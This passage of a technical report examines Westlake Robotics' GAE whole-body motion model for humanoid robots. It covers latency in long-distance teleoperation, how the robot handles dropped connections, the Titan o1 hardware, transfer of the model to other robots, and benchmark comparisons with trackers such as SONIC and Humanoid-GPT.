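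This network would increase the delay of *ExtremControl* only slightly, from 54 milliseconds to about 69. Wang and colleagues tested anticipation of up to 100 milliseconds in simulation, so if GAE's local delay is similar to that of *ExtremControl*, anticipation could cover the full delay from the operator to the robot.

Other companies had made similar long-distance connections before Titan o1's launch. EHangzhou's *Robot dog livestreams a stroll in Hangzhou* (2025) describes a robot dog walking beside West Lake while an operator controlled it from Shanxi, more than 1,300 kilometres away. IMPO's *RealMan Conducts Cross-Regional Teleoperation Humanoid Demonstration 1,200 Kilometers Apart* reports that a trainer in Beijing used a RealMan humanoid at the IROS robotics conference in Hangzhou to hand over a towel and pass fruit. GAE adds whole-body copying over that distance, including steps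 and punches.

### Copying a gesture and handling an object

An operator can make the robot wave without seeing it, because signals only have to travel from the operator to the robot. A delay of 69 or even 200 milliseconds doesn't stop the robot from completing the wave. To handle an object, the operator also needs feedback from the robot, because they have to find out where its hand is before correcting its position.

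*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* breaks down the time from a command to the operator seeing its result:

*T*<sub>total</sub> = *T*<sub>ctrl</sub> + *T*<sub>proc</sub> + max(*T*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *T*<sub>video</sub>

*T*<sub>ctrl</sub> is the time to transmit the command, *T*<sub>proc</sub> is the time to process it, and *T*<sub>video</sub> is the delay of the returning video. *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the response time of body part *i*, and the formula uses the value for the slowest part the task needs. The operator's reaction time adds to these delays.

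No one has published these figures for GAE, but data from other systems allow a rough estimate. The table shows an example in which the robot's hand drifts off course in Hangzhou, the error reaches the operator in Beijing, and the correction travels back to the robot.

| Stage | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's camera, video encoding and display | 100 ms | Video delay that Wu and colleagues measured over local Wi-Fi |
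| Network to Beijing | 15 ms | Half the round trip in the surgical trial |
| Operator's reaction | 200 ms | Typical human reaction |
| Network to Hangzhou | 15 ms | Half the round trip in the surgical trial |
| Motion capture, control and joints | 54 ms | *ExtremControl* with optical capture |
| Total | 384 ms | |

A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels nearly 8 centimetres during the 384-millisecond delay. The distance between the cities accounts for only 30 of those milliseconds. The delay would still be about 354 milliseconds for an operator wearing a headset in the next room, and about 254 for one watching the robot directly. The camera and screen therefore add about 100 milliseconds, more than three times what the 1,300 kilometres between the cities adds over a good fixed line.

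A poor network can greatly increase the delay. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) measured median one-way delays of 8 to 392 milliseconds for commands and 13 to 523 milliseconds for video, depending on the connection. With the longest delay in each range, the loop in the table would take more than a second.

Even so, three operators in that study guided a wire to its target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the one failure. The median time was longest, at 126 seconds, with the local connection. Only nine attempts were local, so this may reflect practice or chance, and it doesn't show that delay helps. The results do suggest that an operator can work around delay when the task allows them to move a little, wait for the picture and correct.

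A bottle on a table allows the same approach. Grasping it from Beijing is good evidence that the system can handle objects remotely, but it only weakly suggests that the delay was short. Delay matters even less when the robot hands fruit to a person, who can reach for it, whereas catching a ball would be a much harder test.

### What the operator sees and feels

The operator must have received some kind of picture, unless somebody in Hangzhou placed the bottle where the robot's hand would close. Wang and colleagues don't describe a camera view, a display or any touch feedback. MANUS presents its gloves only as a way to send finger movements to the robot.

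Delays in the data returning from the robot matter especially when the operator wears a headset. *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality* (2025) explains that the robot can't move until it receives the operator's pose over the network, and the headset can't draw an up-to-date scene until it receives data on the robot's pose and surroundings. A delay in either direction makes the robot hand the operator sees lag behind their own. An operator who trusts the picture may try to correct an error that the robot has already fixed.

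An older humanoid project gave the operator much more feedback. *iCub3 Avatar System* (2022) describes an operator in Genoa visiting an art exhibition in Venice, about 290 kilometres away, through the humanoid iCub3. The wider system can return sight, sound, touch and a sense of weight. Touch would help the operator judge how hard a hand is squeezing, which video rarely shows.

Dozens of robots could return dozens of video streams, but one person can't watch them all closely. A punch that is safe for the robot on screen might hit someone standing near another robot, and GAE can't detect that person.

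### Acting further ahead

Longer routes will exceed the delays for which Wang and colleagues tested GAE. A cable halfway round the world is at least 20,000 kilometres long, so light takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel through it, which equals the entire anticipation range in their tests. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average delay of 164 milliseconds for operations between Asia and the Middle East, over a round trip of 28,000 kilometres. Half that delay plus *ExtremControl*'s local delay would be 136 milliseconds.

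*Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) had already dealt with much longer delays, using the humanoid iCub. The system learned from recorded human movements to predict the rest of a movement from its beginning. In the main experiments, commands took about 750 milliseconds to reach the robot, and video took another 750 to return. To compensate for both delays, the robot had to make each movement about 750 milliseconds before the operator did, so that the video arrived in time with the operator's own movement.

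GAE's anticipation covers only the delay in sending commands to the robot. Covering the delay in the feedback too lets the operator see the movement on time, but the robot then has to act on predictions much earlier. If the operator changes their mind, the iCub system blends its prediction back into the delayed commands, but it can't undo movements the robot has already made.

### When data arrive late or stop

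The controller that balances the robot has to run near it. A round trip to Beijing takes about one and a half of GAE's 20-millisecond control steps, so a controller there would always act on old sensor readings, and the robot would have no balance control if the connection broke. Wang and colleagues don't say where the controller ran, but it was almost certainly in Hangzhou with the robot.

Late poses from the operator have less serious consequences. Software can hold the poses briefly and release them at even intervals, which adds a small constant delay but makes the movement smoother. Engineers can include that delay in *τ*. A connection whose delay keeps changing is harder to handle, because any fixed *τ* will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. In the surgical trial, the Beijing–Hangzhou delay had a standard deviation of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.05 milliseconds on the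 similarly long route to Harbin.

Connections also fail completely. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* reports that a disconnected network cable interrupted a liver operation for about three minutes, even though the hospitals had a dedicated line. A surgical robot on a fixed base can stop and hold its position, but a humanoid that stops with one leg in the air may fall.

Wang and colleagues simulated a lost connection in the frozen-kick test described earlier, and the robot stayed on its feet. This test is the company's main disclosure about lost connections, and it covers the most immediate danger, which is falling.

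Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when the target freezes while the robot is walking, as it could if the connection failed. GAE's target includes velocities, so the last target from a walking operator would still contain forward movement. A walking robot sometimes kept going even when they fed it only its own pose. They also don't report a time limit after which the robot stops and stands still.

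Reconnecting can also be dangerous, because the operator may lower both arms or turn round while the robot holds a pose, and the first new pose could then be far from the old one. Software should move the target gradually between the two or wait for the operator to return to the held pose. GAE may cope well with a gradual change because its training includes interpolated movements, which Wang and colleagues added partly to prepare it for targets specified only at intervals. They don't describe a reconnection test.

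As a further safeguard in the remote surgeries between Asia and the Middle East, a local surgeon stood ready to take over, though the connection never failed. Wang and colleagues don't mention anyone ready to take over in Hangzhou, or an emergency stop. When one operator controls several robots, a failure at the operator's suit would freeze them all. A failure at one robot would affect only that robot, but an operator watching a different one might not notice.

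## The robot's hardware and moving the model to other robots

Titan o1 is a small humanoid with modest strength. According to 智东西, it has 29 motorised joints designed by the company, weighs about 35 kilograms and has a maximum arm load of about 3 kilograms. It has an 8-core processor, and developers can access data from all its sensors. The body folds for transport, and users can swap the tool at the end of the arm.

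The company coverage gives no height or price. The figures in circulation, 134 centimetres and 60,000 US dollars, come from an unverified and inconsistent entry on Humanoid.Guide. An earlier version of the entry listed the robot's strength as 3 kilograms per arm, and a later one changed it to 10 kilograms. The later version also lists a shipping size of about 150 centimetres, which makes little sense because the robot is shorter than that and folds.

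The robot's processor may not be able to run GAE by itself. The network's 852 million parameters take up 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. If it used all of them in each of its 50 control steps a second, the processor would have to read 85 gigabytes a second, about as much as a fast desktop computer's memory can supply. Its mixture-of-experts design probably reduces that, but GAE still seems likely to need an extra computing module or a computer outside the robot. 钟 mentions a standard "computing chip" but doesn't identify it.

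### What a 3-kilogram arm can do

The three-kilogram limit is enough for a torch, a gas detector or a two-litre bottle of water. A 10-centimetre cube of granite weighs about 2.6 kilograms, which is close to the limit, and a 20-centimetre cube weighs about 21. A common size of fire extinguisher is also too heavy, because its powder alone weighs 6 kilograms.

The limit also depends on the arm's position. Three kilograms held 45 centimetres from the shoulder needs a torque of

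3 × 9.81 × 0.45 ≈ 13 newton metres

The same torque would support almost 7 kilograms at 20 centimetres, ignoring the arm's weight. Unitree warns that the arm's load limit on its similar G1 robot varies greatly with posture. The reports on Titan o1 don't specify the posture for its 3-kilogram figure, or whether that figure includes the hand's weight.

Stronger arms alone wouldn't let the robot drag an injured adult to safety. On a level floor, friction under the robot's feet limits how hard it can pull horizontally. If the feet and the load grip the floor equally well, a 35-kilogram robot slips before it can move anything heavier than itself.

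This rules out much of the firefighting and mining work mentioned in TechNode's *Westlake Robotics launches Titan o1 humanoid with real time motion imitation* (2026), but leaves inspection, searching, pressing buttons and carrying sensors. 智东西's August list of suitable uses is more realistic: teaching and research, performance, and data collection. The same article presents hazardous inspection and searches after disasters as future work.

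By September, however, 钟 was reporting that the company had pilot projects in power inspection and emergency rescue, without saying what the robots did there. They may have been gathering training data. 网易's *西湖大学教授创业做具身通用大脑，半年完成4轮5亿元融资* (2026), which includes an interview with Wang Donglin by the Chinese technology outlet 硬氪, says the company wants to put robots into these settings to record whole-body movement.

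### The Unitree G1 and the published results

Titan o1's published specification is almost the same as that of the G1 EDU, the version of the G1 that Unitree sells to developers. The PM01, the third robot in the GAE paper, is a little larger. The table uses Unitree's and EngineAI's own figures for their robots.

| | Titan o1 | Unitree G1 EDU | EngineAI PM01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 134 cm (unverified) | 132 cm | 140 cm |
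| Weight | About 35 kg | About 35 kg or more | 42–43 kg |
| Motorised joints | 29 | 23–43 | 23–24 |
| Thigh and calf length | No figure | 60 cm | 69 cm |
| Maximum arm load | About 3 kg | About 3 kg | No figure |
| Processor | 8-core | 8-core | 4-core |
| Price | $60,000 (unverified) | On request | No figure |

Unitree's basic G1 starts at $16,000, but it has fewer joints than the G1 used with GAE and doesn't support customers' own software development, so comparing its price with the unverified $60,000 would exaggerate the difference.

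Despite the similarity, Wang and colleagues write that Titan o1's shape, joint configuration and hardware all differ from the G1's. A table in *H-Zero* (2025) shows that the 29-joint G1 has six joints in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm. The company has not published that breakdown for Titan o1.

Most of the published evidence for GAE comes from the G1:

| Result | Robot |
|---|---|
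| Launch demonstration, March 2026 | Titan o1 |
| Simulated success rates and tracking errors | Almost certainly the G1, since the rival model in the same tests was trained for it |
| Comparison with and without anticipation | Two G1s |
| Live fighting performance | Two G1s |
| Crawling, kneeling and tool use | G1, as the paper's layout implies |
| Dynamic and interactive movements after fine-tuning | Titan o1 |
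| Three robots following one operator | G1, Titan o1 and PM01 |
| Beijing–Hangzhou control | Not named |
| 5-kilogram load, blow to the pelvis, frozen kick | Not named |

A caption in 网易 describes the Beijing–Hangzhou demonstration as "cross-embodiment", which suggests that it involved more than one type of robot. Wang and colleagues report only pictures and descriptions of Titan o1's results, with no measured success rate or tracking error.

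### Why a controller fails on another body

A trained policy contains a lot of information about one particular robot. *Any2Any* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem of moving a policy to another robot into geometry and how the body responds to forces.

Differences in joints make it hard to move a policy from one robot to another. A policy for the 29-joint G1 outputs 29 numbers, and at least five of them have no matching joint on a PM01. Two robots with 29 joints each may still list them in a different order or mount them at different angles. Suppose both robots have level hip axes, but one robot's axis points straight out to the side and the other's points 10 degrees further forward. Turning the angled joint by 40 degrees moves the foot of a 60-centimetre leg about 38 centimetres forward and 7 centimetres sideways. The same command swings the first robot's leg straight forward,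 which leaves its foot about 7 centimetres out of place. In some ankles, two motors tilt the foot together, so neither motor's angle is the angle of the ankle.

Engineers can correct these mismatches with a fixed conversion between the two sets of joints, but the new robot may still fall. The PM01 is about 20 per cent heavier than the G1 and its legs are 14 per cent longer, so its knees need about 37 per cent more torque to hold the same crouch. If the G1 needs 30 newton metres, the PM01 needs about 41. With the stiffness of 99 newton metres per radian from the earlier knee example, the same command would leave the PM01's knee bent at least 6 degrees further than the G1's.

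Motors matter too. A gearbox that slows a motor by a factor of *N* multiplies the rotor's resistance to acceleration by *N*<sup>2</sup>, as felt at the joint. EngineAI lists a ratio of 25 for its motors, which makes the factor 625. Lan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compensate by choosing new constants for each joint's controller:

*k*<sub>p</sub> = *Iω*<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

*k*<sub>d</sub> = 2*ζω*<sub>n</sub>*I* − *d*

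*I* is the motor's effective inertia at the joint, and *d* is the joint's own damping. *ω*<sub>n</sub> is again the joint's natural frequency, and *ζ* sets how strongly the controller suppresses oscillation. Keeping *ω*<sub>n</sub> and *ζ* the same on both robots makes their joints respond alike, so a joint with twice the inertia gets twice the stiffness. With the old stiffness, it would respond about 30 per cent more slowly, and the policy's corrections would come too late.

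These formulas don't cover the weight of the limbs or contact with the floor. Lan and colleagues leave those to further training.

### Smooth in simulation, stiff on the machine

Friction and backlash make a real robot differ from its simulation and from other robots. If friction in an ankle resists any torque below 1 newton metre and the joint's stiffness is 28.5 newton metres per radian, changing the target angle by less than 2 degrees produces no movement. Backlash is the small gap between gear teeth, and half a degree of backlash at the hip lets the end of a 60-centimetre leg move by about 5 millimetres without the motor turning.

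Westlake Robotics says it built a robot because models that work in simulation become stiff on hardware and cope with fewer situations. 网易 attributes this to "mechanical thresholds" and joint delays, which cause large differences between simulated and real movements. Friction is a plausible reason for the stiffness. A policy trained in simulation makes many small corrections, and if friction keeps a joint from responding to them, the joint stays still until the error is large, then moves suddenly.

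The company plans to run the model on Titan o1, collect data from the joints and use it to improve the model. Owning the design helps because engineers can measure each motor, change its low-level software and put realistic friction and delays into the simulator. They may not have that access to another maker's robot. Wang told 硬氪 that the company does not intend to compete mainly on hardware, though he considers it indispensable.

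The company's own results weaken the argument somewhat. Wang and colleagues did most of their demonstrations on a robot they had not designed, and they describe its movements as smooth. Li and colleagues found that joint errors on a real G1 were not much higher than in simulation. Custom hardware may well help narrow the remaining gap, but showing that would require running GAE on Titan o1 before and after the model had learned from the robot's data. The company has published no such comparison.

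### How GAE moved to Titan o1

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure only as "embodiment-specific fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network, usually for much less time than the original training. They don't report how much motion data or computing the procedure needed, which parts of the network changed, or how well the fine-tuned network tracked movements compared with the G1.

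A new robot would have different proportions and joints. Judging by GAE's design, the team would probably have to refit the body model used in training and generate new target movements before adjusting the final policy. That could be a lot of work, even if it is less than starting again.

Wang and colleagues write that the GAE "framework" transfers, meaning that the same method can produce a controller for another robot. At the launch, the company made a broader claim, that GAE could run on robots of different structures and sizes, which sounds like one finished model that works on all of them.

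### Trajectories or joint angles?

In August, Wang Donglin came closer to the broad claim when he told 硬氪 that GAE suits robots from different makers because it outputs general motion trajectories rather than joint-angle commands for a specific robot model.

The September paper contradicts this, because it defines GAE's output as a target angle for each of the robot's joints. For a G1, the output is a list of 29 target angles, which are commands for that specific robot model.

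Wang may have been describing the input, since GAE receives the operator's movement in a human-body format that can stay the same whichever robot copies it. Or he may have meant an earlier version, although he gave the interview only a month before the paper appeared.

If GAE produced only a general trajectory, each maker would still need a controller to convert it into joint commands without letting the robot fall. That controller would have to solve most of the difficult problems described in the earlier sections. GAE is useful because it solves them itself, but as a result each trained version is specific to one robot body.

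### What other teams have measured

Several teams have moved a motion tracker from the G1 to another humanoid, and two of them reported the resources this took. Both started from SONIC, which controls a G1.

| Transfer | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GAE: G1 to Titan o1 | Fine-tuning, no figures | Demonstrations |
| GAE: G1 to PM01 | No details | Demonstration with one operator and three robots |
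| Any2Any: G1 to LimX Oli and Luna | About 1% of full training's data and computing | Successful transfer |
| TRACE: G1 to Unitree H2 | About 8 hours on one graphics processor | 96.08% success on 67,953 simulated motions |

Yang and colleagues at LimX Dynamics first convert the new robot's joint readings into the G1's layout. They then freeze the original network and train small additions to the parts most sensitive to the robot's dynamics, because retraining everything could overwrite the balance and coordination the network has already learned.

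A common form of these additions is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a layer's original weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and *α* sets the strength of the change. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together have 32,000, or 3.2 per cent as many. Lan and colleagues start with *B* at zero, so the network initially behaves as it did before.

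Training has two phases. The robot first learns to follow a balanced selection of movements, then concentrates on those it often fails, because starting with the hard ones can damage what the network has already learned. A separate training term keeps the new robot's internal motion codes close to the G1's, so that other software can keep sending the same commands.

Eight hours is less than 0.1 per cent of SONIC's original training time, which Lan and colleagues put at 21,000 GPU-hours and Yang and colleagues at 9,000. The reduction in data is smaller, from more than 100 million frames of motion for SONIC to 10 million for TRACE. The 96.08 per cent figure comes from a test that scales its tolerance with the robot's height, so the full-size H2 is allowed to stray further from its target than a G1 before it fails.

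These results make the company's general claim more believable, because they show that a tracker trained for one humanoid can move to a considerably larger one with modest resources. They also show which figures Wang and colleagues could have published. But they don't establish what resources GAE's transfer required, since GAE has about 20 times as many parameters as the 42-million-parameter SONIC and nobody has reported using these methods on it.

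GAE's evidence is more like that in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026), which describes another whole-body controller. Its developers adapted their motion data to a humanoid called the Maker L01 and fine-tuned the G1 version of the controller. The Maker L01 then performed household and logistics tasks under live control, which they call a qualitative demonstration.

*H-Zero* instead trains one walking policy on many robot bodies from the start. The policy can control some similar robots without further training and adapt to others with a small set of examples. This is closer to what "cross-embodiment" suggests to most readers, but *H-Zero* deals with walking, which is much easier than copying a person's whole-body movements. Lan and colleagues note that shared policies can be less accurate and less stable than policies made for one robot.

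### GAE on other makers' robots

The documented cases are the G1 and the PM01. The evidence for the G1 is extensive, but the only evidence for the PM01 is the images of three robots following one operator. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the PM01 needed fine-tuning. It has 23 or 24 joints instead of the G1's 29, so it must at least have needed a different model output.

According to 智东西, the company has adapted GAE to several two-legged humanoids, tested it on them and completed joint deployments with several leading robot makers. The article names none of them. The company's documented use of Unitree and EngineAI robots doesn't confirm these partnerships, because both makers sell versions that customers can program themselves.

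All three robots in the paper are also about the same size. They are 132 to 140 centimetres tall, if the unverified figure for Titan o1 is right, and weigh about 35 to 43 kilograms. Nobody has published a test of GAE on an adult-sized humanoid, which would have to carry far more weight on longer legs.

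## How the model compares with other general motion trackers

Some coverage presented GAE as the world's first general motion model, and at the launch in March 2026 the company said its algorithm was at least six months ahead of those of foreign teams. Publication dates are enough to check the first claim. Checking the second also requires a fair measure of who was ahead, which is harder to find.

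Wang and colleagues are more modest in the September paper, where they call *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a tracker from the American chip company NVIDIA, "currently state-of-the-art" among open-source whole-body controllers. NVIDIA published SONIC in November 2025, four months before Titan o1 launched.

### Earlier trackers and their dates

Real-time whole-body copying is older than any of these large models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*. TWIST, the Teleoperated Whole-Body Imitation System, followed in May 2025, and TWIST2 is its successor. *Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TWIST as a policy for responsive live control of Unitree humanoids and puts its training data at 9.2 million frames (recorded poses), or about 51 hours of movement at 50 frames a second.

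GMT (General Motion Tracking) came out a month after TWIST. *Heracles* (X-Humanoid Heracles Project Team, 2026), released the same month as Titan o1, describes GMT as tracking diverse motions with a single policy. It lists SONIC and *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the Beijing system for backflips and kicks, as later work in the same line. General trackers were therefore already established when Titan o1 appeared.

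| System | Public from | Training | Motion data | Parameters | Robot | Copies a live operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST | May 2025 | One simple network | 9.2 million frames | – | Unitree humanoids | Yes |
| SONIC | November 2025 | One tracker, scaled up | Over 100 million frames, from 700 hours of capture | Up to 42 million | G1 | Yes, by VR or webcam |
| OmniXtreme | February 2026 (paper) | One specialist per motion, then one combined policy | Four motion libraries | – | G1 | Not among its stated contributions |
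| GAE, launch | 23 March 2026 | No details at launch | No details at launch | No details at launch | Titan o1 | Yes |
| Humanoid-GPT | June 2026 | About 300 specialists, then one Transformer | 2 billion frames | Up to 80.4 million | G1 | Yes, by motion capture |
| GAE, paper | September 2026 | Generator, then executor | Over 10,000 hours | 852 million per policy | G1, Titan o1 | Yes |

The data totals are hard to compare because some include motions made by altering existing recordings. At 50 frames a second, 10,000 hours is 1.8 billion frames, close to Humanoid-GPT's 2 billion. But Humanoid-GPT's total contains only roughly 400 million frames of distinct movement, because Qi and colleagues made their collection about five times larger by speeding up and slowing down every recording. GAE's total includes mirrored, stitched and recombined motions, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many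 hours they started with.

### SONIC: one tracker, scaled up

Luo and colleagues argue that motion tracking suits large-scale training because every frame of a recording provides an exact target. Without tracking, engineers have to design a new reward for each skill, since a reward for walking forwards doesn't teach a robot to dance. With tracking, one reward works for any recorded movement, and adding a skill only takes more recordings.

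They began with about 700 hours of motion capture, removed movements that need stairs or a seat, and trained on the remaining 611 hours. To stop common movements from dominating, they divided the recordings into short segments and trained more often, up to a cap, on those the policy often failed.

SONIC has three encoders, networks that convert different inputs into a shared code. One reads robot poses, another reads human poses, and the third reads the positions of the operator's head and hands together with a leg movement for the robot. The code is a list of numbers, each rounded to one of a few fixed levels. A decoder combines it with the robot's sensor readings and outputs joint targets. Training reduces the sum

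*L* = *L*<sub>PPO</sub> + *L*<sub>recon</sub> + *L*<sub>token</sub> + *L*<sub>cycle</sub>

*L*<sub>PPO</sub> is the trial-and-error part, which GAE also uses. *L*<sub>recon</sub> is the error when a second decoder rebuilds the robot's movement from the code, including when the code came from a human pose. *L*<sub>token</sub> is the difference between the codes that the three encoders produce for the same movement. *L*<sub>cycle</sub> is the change in the code after the network converts a human movement into a robot movement and encodes the result.

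Through these terms, SONIC learns to convert human poses into robot movement inside the network, so live control needs no separate retargeting step. GAE also has this advantage, which SONIC's developers described ten months before the GAE paper.

Luo and colleagues varied SONIC's model size, training data and computing separately, and found that increasing each one improved performance. On 7,016 recordings of kinds of movement absent from training, the success rate rose from 98.0 per cent with 1.2 million parameters to 99.6 per cent with 42 million, which cut failures by four-fifths. The largest run used 128 graphics processors for seven days, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. Another run, on 32 processors, took about 9,000 GPU-hours, which may explain why other teams give two different totals for SONIC.

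On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. The average position error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation. The feet were the least accurate, at 53.7 millimetres. Wang and colleagues give no such hardware figures for GAE. SONIC's operators could also control the robot live, either by using a VR headset, hand controllers and ankle trackers or by moving in front of an ordinary webcam.

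### Humanoid-GPT: hundreds of specialists in one Transformer

Training one policy on everything by trial and error has a drawback. An adjustment that improves a cartwheel may make walking worse, and the policy can settle on a cautious compromise that fails the hardest movements. OmniXtreme's developers blame this interference for the poor results of earlier general trackers on fast motions. Humanoid-GPT, from the Chinese robotics company Galbot and several universities, avoids it by training in stages:

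1. A network measures how fast and how widely each joint swings in every recording. Software then sorts the recordings into about 300 groups with similar rhythms, most containing 1,000 to 2,000 recordings.
2. A separate policy learns each group by reinforcement learning, with privileged information from the simulator.
3. A Transformer, the "student", learns from all these specialists. It controls the simulated robot, while the specialist for that movement calculates what it would do in the same situation. Training moves the student's command towards the specialist's.

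The third stage uses DAgger (dataset aggregation), with the student controlling the robot. If the student learned only from runs controlled by the specialists, it would rarely encounter the awkward positions that its own mistakes create, and it wouldn't know how to recover from them.

The Transformer reads the last 32 control steps, or 0.64 seconds, and its training loss is

Σ<sub>*k*=0…31</sub> ℓ(*a*<sup>student</sup><sub>*t*−*k*</sub>, *a*<sup>specialist</sup><sub>*t*−*k*</sub>)

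where *a* is a joint command and ℓ grows with the difference between the two commands. The network can use only the present and past at each step, as on a live robot, but it learns from all 32 steps in a single pass.

Qi and colleagues tested between 128 and 1,024 specialists and found that about 384 worked best. When there were too few, each specialist had to cover very different movements, and when there were too many, they gave the student conflicting examples. Training took about 12,000 GPU-hours for the specialists and 3,000 on faster GPUs for the Transformer.

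OmniXtreme goes further and trains one specialist for each motion. A single policy then learns from all the specialists by flow matching, in which training mixes random noise into a specialist's command and the network learns to remove it. A second, smaller network adds a correction to each command to account for the limits of real motors. With this system, a G1 robot can do flips and breakdance.

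GAE falls between these approaches. It uses a generator and an executor instead of Humanoid-GPT's hundreds of specialists. The executor still learns by trial and error, whereas Humanoid-GPT's Transformer learns by imitating its specialists' commands. In live use, Humanoid-GPT also needs separate software to retarget the operator's poses.

### GAE's scores against SONIC

Wang and colleagues compared GAE with SONIC in simulation on three sets of about 50 movements each, all excluded from GAE's training. The easy set includes walking and waving, the medium set running, kicking and squatting, and the hard set jumping, crawling and standing up. They applied the 50-centimetre rule for success to both models.

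| Test set | Model | Success | Position error | Velocity error | Angular velocity error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | SONIC | 95.4% | 0.036 | 0.271 | 0.923 | 0.224 |
| Easy | GAE | 97.3% | 0.033 | 0.244 | 1.382 | 0.275 |
| Medium | SONIC | 85.2% | 0.045 | 0.437 | 1.385 | 0.278 |
| Medium | GAE | 96.9% | 0.046 | 0.263 | 1.076 | 0.269 |
| Hard | SONIC | 77.7% | 0.043 | 0.595 | 1.489 | 0.367 |
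| Hard | GAE | 93.9% | 0.045 | 0.241 | 1.443 | 0.347 |

The difference is about one movement in 50 on the easy set, which could be luck, and about eight on the hard set, which luck alone would rarely produce. GAE completed more of the difficult movements, but SONIC had slightly lower position errors on the medium and hard sets, and lower rotation errors on the easy one. GAE's clearest advantage in accuracy was in velocity, where its error on the hard set was less than half of SONIC's.

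The 50-centimetre rule may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they measured the distance in the room or relative to the robot's body. SONIC copies the shape of a movement without trying to follow its path across the floor, and Luo and colleagues avoided a success rule based on position in the room. When Wu and colleagues tested SONIC, it drifted an average of 29 centimetres from the target path on motion-capture recordings and 58 centimetres on VR recordings, even in the attempts it completed. If Wang and colleagues measured distance in the room, SONIC could have failed many movements while staying upright and in the right pose.

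The test also leaves out GAE's most distinctive feature, its ability to anticipate movements. Its hard-set scores are identical to those for *τ* = 0 in the anticipation experiment, so GAE received the movements without delay and didn't have to anticipate them. The comparison might have favoured GAE more if both models had received data 80 milliseconds late.

The scores also cannot show which part of GAE's design helped, because GAE is a much larger network than SONIC and was trained on more data with a different method. SONIC is the only outside baseline. Wang and colleagues did not test Humanoid-GPT, although Galbot had released its code by June.

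Wu and colleagues' tracker beat SONIC by a similar margin. On their own motion-capture test, it scored 91.7 per cent against SONIC's 75.7, a lead of 16.0 points, compared with GAE's 16.2 on its hard set. They used about 220 hours of motion, about 400 GPU-hours and a network of three to four million parameters, judging by its layer sizes. Their test recordings came from the same sources as their training data, which probably helped. Even so, a tracker doesn't need to be as large as GAE to beat SONIC by 16 points on its developers' own test.

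### Why SONIC has so many different scores

Several teams have tested SONIC, and its results show how much a score depends on the test. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) includes one of the largest of these tests, which uses recordings from AMASS, a public motion-capture collection. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced another in *HumanTracker*, using test recordings from a new 153-hour collection that they divided into four kinds of movement.

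| Tested by | Motions | Main rule for failure | SONIC's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 7,016 recordings | Height error above 25 cm | 98.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | 68,326 recordings from another collection | Same | 97.2% |
| *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination* | 8,802 recordings | Height errors, with limits scaled to the robot | 98.41% |
| Liu and colleagues | Interaction movements | Height error above 25 cm, or too much rotation | 97.6% |
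| Liu and colleagues | Ground movements | Same | 20.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | 181 ten-second motion-capture clips | Same | 75.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 67 ten-second VR clips | Same | 82.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | About 50 hard movements | Any tracked point more than 50 cm off | 77.7% |

The choice of movements strongly affects the results. SONIC completed nearly all of Liu and colleagues' interaction movements, which imitate actions such as handling objects, but only a fifth of the ground movements, such as kneeling and rolling.

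The success rate also depends on how failure is defined. *SONIC-K1* (2026) describes a version of SONIC for a small humanoid called the K1. In one simulator, it succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time when the robot only had to stay up, but 93.1 per cent under a stricter rule that also limits errors in foot position. A version trained on 10 clips passed the stricter rule 63.6 per cent of the time, so a very limited tracker can score in the sixties.

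The difference between SONIC's reported results is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues took their motion-capture clips from BONES-SEED, a public part of SONIC's own motion collection. SONIC failed almost a quarter of these clips, although it may have trained on some of them. Luo and colleagues used a similar rule for success and the same physics engine, and reported that SONIC succeeded on 98.5 per cent of movements that were new to it. The gap may be due to the version of SONIC, the extra rotation limit or the way each team started the robot and supplied the motion.

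Scores are therefore comparable when one team runs several models on the same movements under the same rule. GAE's 93.9 per cent can be compared with SONIC's 77.7, subject to the doubt about drift, but not with Humanoid-GPT's best score of 92.58 or SONIC's other score of 98.5. Error figures need the same care, because some papers average joint angles in radians and others average distances in metres or millimetres.

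### Humanoid-GPT and SONIC on the same test

Liu and colleagues tested four trackers with the same recordings, robot model and scoring software. The recordings came from their own collection, whose 24 performers include dance teachers and fitness coaches. None of the trackers had trained on that collection.

| Movement | GMT | TWIST2 | SONIC | Humanoid-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 17.0% | 60.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
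| Highly dynamic | 36.2% | 39.9% | 82.1% | 86.9% |
| Interaction | 81.4% | 91.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Ground | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 32.9% |

Humanoid-GPT does better than SONIC on dynamic and ground movements, and the two perform almost equally on the rest. It also follows joint angles more closely, with an average error of 0.046 radians (2.6 degrees) on daily movements, compared with 0.102 radians (5.8 degrees) for SONIC.

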